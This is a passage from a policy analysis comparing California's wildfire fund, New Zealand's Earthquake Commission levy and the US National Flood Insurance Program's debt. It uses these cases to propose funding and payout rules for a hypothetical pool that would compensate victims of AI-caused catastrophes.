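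Keeping the accounts separate prevents Eaton claims from using up the money for the next fire. An AI pool could do the same, so that victims of E and future victims would not compete for each year's contributions. But if the old account runs out, the people it was meant to compensate cannot draw on the new one.

The new account could operate only if every eligible utility agreed to join. They had good reason to join because membership supported their credit ratings. An AI pool should not copy this rule, because A could then block the refill by refusing to join.

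Much of the $18 billion will not arrive for years, and even the full amount may be too little. The California Earthquake Authority estimated that a fund would need about $36 billion to have a 75% chance of lasting 20 years, according to Risk & Insurance's *California Faces $36 Billion Price Tag to Build Durable Wildfire Catastrophe Fund* (2026).

### Utilities ask for a lower bill

In 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom proposed reducing what utilities would owe after future fires. Insurers, local governments and some victims would have recovered less. Insurers warned that premiums could rise by up to 50%, and people who had lost homes in the Eaton fire protested outside the governor's mansion. At the end of August, Newsom dropped most of the plan.

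The remaining bill would have created a state programme to pay victims faster. The programme would have decided within 60 days whether a claim was valid and made an offer within another 30, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers strike wildfire deal* (2026). The chief executives of Edison and PG&E complained that the bill did too little to protect investors. It died on September 1 without a vote in the Assembly, and Edison's share price rose by nearly 9% that day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers kill wildfire bill after utility complaints* (2026). The Assembly's speaker said that Californians expected more than "half measures", but the utilities had also shown they could help stop a bill that offered them too little.

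The utilities now want a permanent limit on what shareholders pay after a fire the company imprudently caused, and want customers to pay the rest. Under current law, the limit ends when the old fund and the new account run out. Edison and PG&E have told investors they may cut spending on their networks unless they get more protection, and PG&E is deferring $2 billion of projects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Utilities lobby for shield from wildfire costs* (2026). Consumer groups reply that companies will be less careful if they have less to lose. Edison's profit rose from $1.3 billion in 2024 to $4.5 billion in the year of the fire, which makes its request harder to defend.

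Edison's liability limit has so far survived the Eaton fire, although disasters tempt legislators to raise such limits. The companies are the ones trying to change the terms. Company A would probably do the same after E's catastrophe. It could threaten to delay new data centres, as PG&E has delayed its projects, and it could move its investment elsewhere more easily than PG&E can.

### New Zealand quadruples its levy

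New Zealand's Earthquake Commission (EQC) covers homes against earthquakes and is funded by a levy people pay with their home and contents insurance. By September 2010 it had saved just over NZ$6 billion. A series of earthquakes then struck the Canterbury region, including one in February 2011 that killed 185 people in and around Christchurch.

In the year to June 2011, EQC recorded NZ$11.4 billion in claims and expenses, against NZ$4.2 billion of reinsurance. The losses wiped out its reserve and left the government with a shortfall of NZ$1.2 billion, according to Insurance Day's *NZ government left to fund NZ$1.2bn quake fund shortfall*. The law already required the government to cover any shortfall, so nobody had to negotiate a rescue. The finance minister, Bill English, said EQC would continue to pay homeowners in full.

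New Zealand's prime minister, John Key, had said he would prefer not to raise the Earthquake Commission levy. But in October 2011 his government announced that the levy would triple from 5 to 15 cents per NZ$100 of cover. The most a typical homeowner could owe rose from NZ$69 to NZ$207 a year, an increase of about NZ$2.65 a week. interest.co.nz's *Compulsory Earthquake Commission levy to treble from February* describes the increase as the first step in a 30-year plan to rebuild the reserve.

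The government chose the levy over an earthquake tax on everyone, but taxpayers still paid a great deal. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Public sector funding for the recovery in Canterbury* put the government's total cost at about NZ$13 billion, including EQC's costs and a separate NZ$5.5 billion recovery fund.

Another earthquake struck near Kaikōura in November 2016, before EQC had rebuilt its reserve. The government raised the levy again, to 20 cents, from November 2017. It hoped to save NZ$1.75 billion within ten years, according to Insurance News' *NZ raises EQC premium after funds depleted*. That is less than a third of what EQC had before the Canterbury earthquakes. Officials warned that saving this amount might take about 30 years, allowing for future disasters.

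EQC needed help again between 2018 and 2020, when the government gave it NZ$370 million under the guarantee. EQC had to repay only the last NZ$130 million, which it has done. The scheme's current rules describe the guarantee as a loan, and a government statement sets out how taxpayers and levy payers share the costs.

Political support for the levy seems to have held. The levy quadrupled in less than six years, and a new government that took office days before the second increase let it go ahead. This is weaker evidence of support among homeowners, who could avoid the levy only by giving up their insurance. EQC admitted "mistakes and missteps" after the Canterbury earthquakes and said it had learned to communicate better with the people affected. A pool that paid slowly or badly could lose public support even if people accepted the price.

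### American flood insurance stays in debt

The US National Flood Insurance Program had saved too little for a very large disaster, partly because it had long charged many property owners less than their risk justified. It borrowed about $17 billion from the Treasury after Hurricane Katrina and the other storms of 2005. In 2017 it reached its borrowing limit of $30.4 billion with claims from Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria still to pay.

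That October, Congress cancelled $16 billion of the debt so that the programme could borrow again. A sponsored column in Insurance Journal later put the likely claims from the three hurricanes at about $9.7 billion, nearly 40% less than the estimate that had persuaded Congress to act. Cancelling the debt allowed the programme to pay claims, but it did not fix the programme's prices or its dependence on loans. The programme borrowed another $2 billion in February 2025 and now owes $22.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

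Policyholders pay the interest through their premiums. An older Congressional Research Service text, in InsuranceNewsNet's *Congressional Research Service issues insight white paper*, put the programme's payments since 2005 at $6.17 billion in interest and $2.82 billion in principal. People who bought their first policy in 2020 were therefore helping to pay for a 2005 hurricane.

In 2021 the programme began to base premiums more closely on each property's flood risk. This was sensible after years of low prices, but many people could refuse to pay more. The number of policies has fallen by roughly 500,000 in five years, to 4.5 million, and price increases were a big factor, according to the Associated Press' *Millions who need flood insurance the most don’t have it*. The debt is now about $5,000 per policy. It would be about $4,500 if those 500,000 policies were still in force.

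Congress has extended the National Flood Insurance Program for short periods 36 times since the end of the 2017 fiscal year (Hemenway, *National Flood Insurance Program's Authority to Expire in December*, 2026). During the 43-day government shutdown of autumn 2025, the programme could not sell or renew policies. It could still pay claims with the money it had, but its borrowing limit fell from more than $30 billion to $1 billion. If a major hurricane had struck in those weeks, people with valid policies could have had to wait for Congress to act before their claims were paid. The latest extension runs until December 11, 2026 (National Association of Home Builders, *National Flood Insurance Program Extended Through Dec. 11*, 2026).

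Congress renews the flood programme for months at a time, even though insurers, mortgage lenders and estate agents lobby for long extensions, while it renews the terrorism insurance programme for years. One likely reason is that the terrorism programme has no old debt, so Congress can renew it without deciding who should pay for past losses.

### Why recovery went differently

| | New Zealand | California | US flood programme |
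| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can raise the charge | The government | The legislature | The federal agency, within limits set by Congress |
| Can those who pay leave? | Only by giving up their insurance | Electricity customers mostly cannot | Many homeowners can |
| Help with the shortfall | Reinsurance and a government guarantee | A new account, but only for later fires | Treasury loans with interest |
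| Position after the loss | Higher levy, much smaller reserve | Old fund may run out, new one mostly unfilled | $22.5 billion of debt |

New Zealand restored a steady income more successfully than it rebuilt its reserve. The government could raise the levy quickly, and almost everyone with a home policy had to pay it. California also relied on payers who could not easily leave. The American programme tried to correct its prices while customers were free to leave, and their premiums still included interest on past losses.

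New Zealand also had help that an AI pool may not get. Reinsurers eventually paid more than NZ$5 billion towards the Canterbury claims, and taxpayers covered part of the rest. Without that help, EQC might have ended up deep in debt even with a levy that was easy to raise.

### Rules to settle before a loss

After a catastrophe, each member and each group of victims will know which rule suits it. An AI pool's law should therefore answer these questions from the start:

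| Decision | A possible rule for the example pool |
| --- | --- |
| Is the event covered? | An independent administrator decides within 30 days whether a member's model was probably involved, and leaves fault for later |
| Who pays people quickly? | An administrator already under contract, with power to pay advances |
| Who waits if money is short? | Injured people and households come before businesses and insurers, with some money kept for later illnesses |
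| How do members divide the bill? | By revenue in the last full year before the loss, with a stated limit on what each owes if another member fails |
| How much can the pool collect each year? | $800 million towards the old loss, with ordinary contributions on top |
| Who lends the rest? | The government, or private lenders with its guarantee, on terms set in advance |
| What will members pay afterwards? | A board raises contributions within a range, without a new vote in Congress |

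Without the loan, a yearly cap would make some victims wait a decade for their money. The cap limits A's bill to $337 million a year, which A could budget for, whereas it would almost certainly fight a bill for $3.4 billion. Congress could still change any of these rules after a catastrophe, but A would have to persuade it to take money from people who already had a legal right to be paid.
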